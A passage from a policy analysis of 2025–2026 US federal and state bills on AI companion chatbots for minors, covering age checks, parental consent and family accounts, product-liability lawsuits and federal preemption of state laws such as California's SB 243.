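The reported text limits the checks to companions, which resolves part of this objection, but the objection still applies to adults who use companions. In its response to the rewrite, EFF says that the permitted methods are still tied to a person's real identity and that millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank. This is true of the methods the bill names, but the bill may also allow software that estimates age from a face without identifying anyone.

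Face estimation protects privacy better but is less accurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024. On a set of visa photographs, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014, and errors were generally larger for women's faces. An overestimate of one year is enough for a 17-year-old to pass as an adult. A company can reduce that risk by asking anyone who looks younger than, say, 25 for identification, but many adults in their early twenties would then have to show their documents.

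Neither version of the bill gives users a right to appeal a wrong age-check result. Under the reported text, a company may offer an adult another way to verify their age but does not have to.

Minors can also evade the checks. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied internet searches in US states that had introduced age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51 percent, while searches for a large noncompliant site rose by 48 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 24 percent. When Britain began enforcing similar checks in July 2025, Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400 percent.

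These figures include adults who did not want to show identification, so we cannot tell from them how many minors got through. They do suggest that some users would move to companions that ignore the law and may have weaker safeguards. Still, an age check may stop a curious 12-year-old even if determined teenagers can get around it. Doe's son found Character.AI in an app store that listed it for ages 12 and up, and even an imperfect check might have kept him out.

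### Breadth

Days before the committee vote, EFF warned that the bill could stop a student from asking a homework tool about algebra, or a teenager from returning a purchase through a customer service chat. EFF feared that, under the introduced text, an AI tutor could count as an AI companion just for saying "good question".

The reported text defines a companion more narrowly, which largely answers those examples. EFF accepts that the rewrite addresses some of its broadest concerns, but still thinks that a service bot could fall under the definition by expressing sympathy, and that the higher penalties will lead small developers to block minors rather than risk a mistake. The second worry is reasonable even if most tutors are outside the ban, because a company can't be sure how a court would classify a general assistant.

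The rewrite does not resolve the objection that some minors would lose something useful. EFF gives the example of an isolated teenager who practises conversation with a chatbot, and ITIF adds that young people use companions for advice and emotional support with less pressure. The most isolated teenagers may lose the most from a ban and also be the most at risk from a bad companion chatbot.

The bill has no exception for a companion that has passed a clinical trial or that a doctor supervises. Such an exception would preserve some of the benefit without giving minors access to ordinary companions. ITIF would also treat age groups differently, since a blanket ban treats 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds alike despite their difference in maturity.

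### Parental consent

Neither version lets a parent consent to a child's use of a companion. EFF imagines a parent on military deployment who wants to set up an AI storyteller for a young child. The parent could pass the age check, but the provider would have to require the child to have their own account, and then refuse it. The bill doesn't punish a parent who hands a child a device with a verified account open, so some families would probably do that.

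The sponsors can reply that parental consent protects a child only if the parent understands the product. Matthew Raine and his wife thought ChatGPT was a study tool and might well have agreed to it. According to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026), Garcia believed her son was using "something like a video game". Neither family would have learned from a consent form how the chatbot would behave months later.

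That is a good argument against relying on parental consent alone. It is less persuasive as a reason to overrule a parent who knows what an AI companion is, can read the conversations and still wants their 17-year-old to have it. The GUARD Act treats that parent the same as one who doesn't know the app is on the phone.

### Family accounts

Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, based the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) on parental control and consent. Under the version in the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. The company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before a user aged 13 to 17 opened an account. The parent could then choose a family account or an ordinary one fixed at the most protective settings.

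A family account would let parents limit time, turn off notifications and rewards, restrict how long the chatbot remembers a conversation, and read a full record of the chats. The bill expressly excludes chatbots limited to customer service or education, which addresses the objection about breadth more clearly than the GUARD Act does. But it covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it might not cover Meta AI, which is built into Instagram and WhatsApp.

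The committee's August 2026 amendments would require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, where there is a family account, notify the parents.

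That last duty might have mattered most to the Raines. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nobody alerted his parents. Nhando objected in May that neither bill would require a company to act on any of those messages. The amended CHATBOT Act would require it to act, but the Raines would have received an alert only if they had chosen a family account. The GUARD Act still has no such duty, and it could have kept Adam off ChatGPT only if a court treated ChatGPT as a companion.

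The notice itself might have helped Doe and Garcia by telling them that their sons were signing up for a chatbot. With a family account, Doe could have read the messages about self-harm as they arrived instead of finding them later on the boy's phone. The GUARD Act would have gone further and barred both boys from Character.AI's companions, if the age check worked.

The CHATBOT Act's weak point is that it does not require age checks. Its duties begin when a company knows, or the circumstances make it reasonably clear, that a user is a minor. Nhando notes that the bill would largely not cover a child who lies about their age. EFF expects the opposite problem, that companies afraid of liability would check everyone's age anyway. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* adds that the bill would lock one product design into law.

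EFF also objects to the chat records, which would attract hackers and could be misused in family disputes. The records have a drawback for teenagers too, since some will ask a chatbot only what they are afraid to ask at home. A parent who can read everything may discover a crisis or drive the teenager to another service.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* that OpenAI supported Cruz's CHATBOT Act while parents were rallying behind Hawley's GUARD Act. OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer Cruz's bill, which would let it keep teenage users whom Hawley's might remove.

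Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF, calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. Ambrose proposes that parents mark a device as a child's once, in its settings. Apps with age-restricted content would then have to check for that signal and block the child. This avoids collecting identity documents, but it protects only children whose parents turn the setting on.

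### A right to sue

Senator Richard Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) at the hearing and introduced it with Hawley two weeks later. It would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court under product liability rules. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley said that a family can sue the manufacturer if a faulty toy car hurts their child, and that he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

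Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a family could win a lawsuit by showing that a developer designed a product carelessly or failed to warn of a foreseeable risk, and that this caused the harm. In most design cases, the family would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. A developer could not easily claim that the danger was obvious to a minor, because the bill presumes that it was not.

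This bill would have helped Doe most directly. It would make terms of service unenforceable if they rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability, so she would have had a strong argument against both arbitration and the $100 cap. It would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says could raise due process problems in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

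Garcia and the Raines were able to sue without the Act, but it would have given them a federal claim and settled the argument over whether AI software is a product. The Raines would still have to prove that ChatGPT's design caused Adam's death, which OpenAI disputes. The bill relies on the threat of damages to make companies design safer chatbots. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, told the hearing that a day in court "gets their attention in a hurry". The bill would not keep any minor away from a chatbot.

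The two approaches can work together, as Hawley's sponsorship of both suggests. The GUARD Act is meant to keep minors away from one kind of chatbot, while the AI LEAD Act would let families seek compensation for harm from any kind.

### What companies have changed

Character.AI went furthest, first limiting users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ending such chats for them by 25 November 2025. It kept other features available to them, such as interactive stories. The company estimates ages from users' behaviour and other signals, and can ask for a selfie or identification when someone disputes the result. There seems to be no independent count of how many minors still get past these checks.

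OpenAI chose to let teenagers keep using ChatGPT, but in a different version. On the day of the hearing, it announced software that would predict which users were under 18, Insurance Journal reported. Parental controls followed that month, and the wide rollout of age prediction began in January 2026. When a user's age is unclear, the software is supposed to apply the teenage settings, which adults can remove by verifying their age.

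Early evidence on ChatGPT's safeguards was mixed. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, tested the parental controls in October 2025 and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The parent did receive an alert about a conversation on suicide, but only after about a day. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the age prediction software had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, an error rate that would affect millions of teenage users.

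Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend all access to those characters for teenagers until a new version was ready. The suspension would also apply to users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use the general Meta AI assistant, so the suspension did not address the failures Torney had described to the Senate.

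## Should Congress or the states set the rules?

Several states already regulate chatbots, so a federal law would have to either work alongside their rules or replace them. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and Congress can choose how much state law to displace. Displacing state law in this way is called preemption.

A federal floor sets a national minimum and leaves states free to require more, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling also blocks stricter state rules. Suppose Congress required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software. California could still require hourly reminders if that rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress can also block state laws for some years without setting a comparable federal rule.

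Even when a federal law does not mention state law, courts set aside a state rule if a company cannot obey both, or if the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. This is called conflict preemption.

### The GUARD Act's clause on state laws

Under a clause in both versions of the GUARD Act, nothing in the Act may affect the enforcement of a state law that is "at least as protective of users of artificial intelligence chatbots" as the Act itself. The Act therefore sets a minimum that states may exceed, but the U.S. Senate text gives no method for comparing the Act with a state law that is stricter on one point and looser on another.

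California's SB 243 is a law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is looser than the GUARD Act on the points that matter most to Hawley, because it lets minors use companion chatbots and does not require age verification. But it is stricter in other ways:

- The operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
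- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. The reported text of the GUARD Act requires only one such notice per conversation.
- A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The GUARD Act gives families no right to sue.

A court could compare the two laws as a whole. A company sued under SB 243 would then argue that the clause does not preserve California's law, because a ban protects minors more than reminders do. Or the court could compare the laws provision by provision. The clause would then easily preserve California's suicide protocol and right to sue, since the GUARD Act has neither.

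Most of SB 243 would probably survive on either reading. The clause preserves protective laws but does not expressly cancel the others, so the company would still have to show a conflict. That would be hard, because the company could comply with both laws by barring minors from its companions and running California's suicide protocol for adults. But establishing this might take years of litigation.

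California's rules for minors would also matter, because SB 243 covers chatbots that are capable of meeting a user's social needs, while the GUARD Act's definition depends on how a chatbot behaves. A court might decide that ChatGPT is a companion under California law but not under the GUARD Act. A teenager like Adam Raine could then keep using ChatGPT, and only the state law would require a crisis referral.

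A state law that protected privacy by barring chatbot companies from asking for identification would be a harder case. Its supporters could call it more protective of users, but it would obstruct the age checks central to the GUARD Act. A court would probably rule in favour of the age checks, though the clause leaves the question open.

It is also unclear whether "State law or regulation" includes ordinary negligence claims, which rest on judges' past decisions. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court read a similar phrase in a boat safety law to cover only statutes and regulations. If courts read the GUARD Act's clause the same way, it would not expressly preserve claims like the Raines' negligence claim, although nothing in the Act expressly blocks them either.

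### What the states have done

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Only a handful of states, including California, Maine and New York, had chatbot laws by February 2026, according to KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026).

None of these three laws bars minors from using companion chatbots. Maine's prohibits a business from using a chatbot in a way that misleads consumers into thinking it is human, unless the business discloses that it is not. New York's covers companions for users of every age. Operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. California's law adds a right to sue and rules for users known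 to be minors.

California came close to doing so. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. Newsom said he shared the bill's goal but feared it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. His concern was reasonable, because no company can easily promise that a chatbot is incapable of a bad reply. The GUARD Act's sponsors, however, want a total ban on companion chatbots for minors.

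Colorado's HB 1263 regulates more of the product's design. According to Digital Watch's *Colorado targets AI chatbot safety*, the bill would bar companies from offering children rewards for engagement and require reasonable safeguards against emotional dependence, including romantic role play. Those rules address the attachment Megan Garcia described without banning every companion chatbot.

Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* cites parents and advocates who say that Google's lobbyists wrote the Colorado bill and that it would make companies harder to hold accountable. State representative Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, told reporters that the sponsors had consulted tech companies to produce a bill the companies could reasonably implement. Consultation is normal in any legislature and does not show that a company chose the wording.

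The pattern across states is stronger evidence of industry influence. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar bills in six states. All but Georgia's include an exception for web applications that could exempt popular chatbots from Google and Meta. The bills also restrict victims' lawsuits, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce them. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google was helping draft such laws while pushing for loopholes, and that tech companies wanted to exempt some of their key products.

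Advocacy groups have their own template. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model state law endorsed by more than 70 organisations, treats chatbots as products and holds their makers liable for the harm they cause. The 126 bills are therefore not all independent, because many state legislators are choosing between texts that the same national interests would put before Congress.

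### The case for one national rule

Ambrose argues that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance and still fail to protect children meaningfully. Writing about AI law more broadly in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". He says experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The Trump administration and the tech industry have also pressed Congress to override some state AI laws.

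The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how they differ. New York and California both require reminders every three hours, so one feature can satisfy both. If a third state required them every hour, a company could send them hourly everywhere or only in that state. Camacho thought Colorado's bill was narrow enough for companies to comply there without changing how they operate elsewhere. Differing definitions are a bigger problem, because a company has to work out state by state whether its product counts as a companion, and Google can afford the lawyers for that more easily than a start-up can.

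Protection also varies by state. California gives teenagers a right to sue that they don't have in states without a chatbot law. A federal floor would fix this by setting a minimum for every state while leaving California's protections in place. Only the argument about compliance costs supports a federal ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules.

### The case for the states

States have moved faster than Congress. Newsom signed SB 243 fifteen days before Hawley filed the GUARD Act, and it took effect four months before the Senate committee voted on Hawley's bill. Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose* makes the same argument against an earlier federal proposal to stop states from enforcing AI safety laws, citing laws that New York, California, Tennessee and Texas had already passed.

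State laws also let people compare approaches. California requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they make, which might help show whether referrals work. But the first reports are not due until July 2027, and the number of referrals won't show how many helped.

Many supporters of state laws do not trust Congress to act. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill mainly about social media, passed the Senate 91-3 in 2024 but stalled in the House. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. "For years, heartbroken parents have demanded Congress take action", KOSA's sponsors, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, said in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026). If Congress blocked state laws and then failed to pass its own, children would have less protection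 than they have now.

Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* quotes Blumenthal as saying of the online safety bills, "Preemption should not be a part of it, period."

### What the rival federal measures would do to state law

| Measure | Effect on state law | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Preserves laws "at least as protective" | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| KIDS Act | Overrides conflicting laws but preserves more protective ones | Passed the House on 29 June 2026 |
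| CHATBOT Act | Not addressed in the committee's summary | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee on 5 August 2026 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Released in June 2026 |
| Senate AI draft | Overrides state AI laws | Reported in September 2026 |
| Blackburn's package with the White House | Three-year block in the White House's offer; final scope undecided | In negotiation in June 2026 |

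The KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), which the House approved by 267 votes to 117, is the only one of these measures to have passed either chamber. Its chatbot provisions, known as the SAFE Bots Act, apply when a provider knows or should have known that a user is a minor. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the main duties are that the chatbot must disclose that it is AI, must not falsely claim to be a licensed professional, must give crisis resources when a minor brings up suicide, and must advise a break after three continuous hours. Providers also need policies on risks such as sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs. These duties are close to California's and much milder than a ban.

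The KIDS Act's approach to state law also avoids much of the GUARD Act's ranking problem. A court would ask whether a state law conflicts with the federal one, and states could keep laws that give minors greater protection. SB 243 should survive without anyone deciding which law is better overall, because a company can follow both. A state could also pass its own version of the GUARD Act. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* describes the KIDS Act as a set of baseline standards and says it omits the wider preemption of state AI laws that Silicon Valley wants.

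Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the package's preemption language would have prevented landmark cases in California against social media companies. Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the package for the House Democrats, replied that the language was meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. Both could be right if the language protects new state statutes better than it protects lawsuits under general state law.

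The CHATBOT Act's effect on state law is less clear. The Senate Commerce Committee summary describes the Act's family accounts and parental consent but doesn't mention state law. This uncertainty would matter most in a state that banned AI companions for minors. Unless the Act expressly preserved stricter state laws, a company could argue that such a ban obstructs Congress's decision to leave the choice to parents.

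Two drafts deal with AI in general. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed blocking state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The block would cover laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It might cover a rule about how a company trains a companion chatbot, but probably not one about reminders in a finished app.

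The Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft based on a Reuters report. A duty of care could help children too, but whether it would make up for losing a state law like SB 243 depends on what the duty covers and who can enforce it.

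### White House policy

The White House has tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, and Congress later rejected a second attempt. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft legislation to preempt them.

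The order does make an exception for children, forbidding the advisers to recommend preempting lawful state rules on "child safety protections". But the exception limits only that recommendation, not the Justice Department's lawsuits, and Congress is free to ignore it. The order also does not define child safety. SB 243's reminders for minors would presumably count, but its suicide protocol protects adults as well, so a bill that followed the exception might preserve only part of the law.

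The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's general AI law, SB-205, but has so far not joined one against a chatbot law. The Denver newspaper Westword reported that the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement of SB-205.

In 2026 the White House offered to support KOSA, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas called the NO FAKES Act, and a federal age verification requirement if Congress blocked state AI regulation for three years, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that Blackburn, who led the talks in the Senate, promised no "blanket preemption".

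The talks did not go smoothly. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in June that White House factions disagreed about how broadly to preempt state laws, and that child safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting them at all. In Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026), a conservative leader who also had reservations called the package "the last shot of this White House" to win over part of the populist revolt against AI. KOSA deals mainly with platforms such as social media, so under these terms families might gain protection there but lose state rules on chatbots.

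### Negotiations since August

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee advanced two chatbot bills by voice vote, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. The second, by Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can remember their conversations. Before the vote, the committee weakened Markey's bill by removing its private right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The committee also advanced KOSA and a bill to study AI toys. The GUARD Act was not on the agenda because it had come through the Judiciary Committee.

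Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, said the committee would now seek votes on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The two chambers planned to start on compromise language in the autumn (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Their main disagreement was over KOSA's duty of care, which the House package expressly disclaims.

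There has been no public sign of a compromise since then. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the midterm elections, on electricity costs.

The elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Cantwell would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely. But a federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favour light regulation. The threat could also result in no federal law, which would leave the state laws in force.

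States may move faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In states whose chatbot laws give victims no right to sue, the attorney general decides whether the law is enforced.
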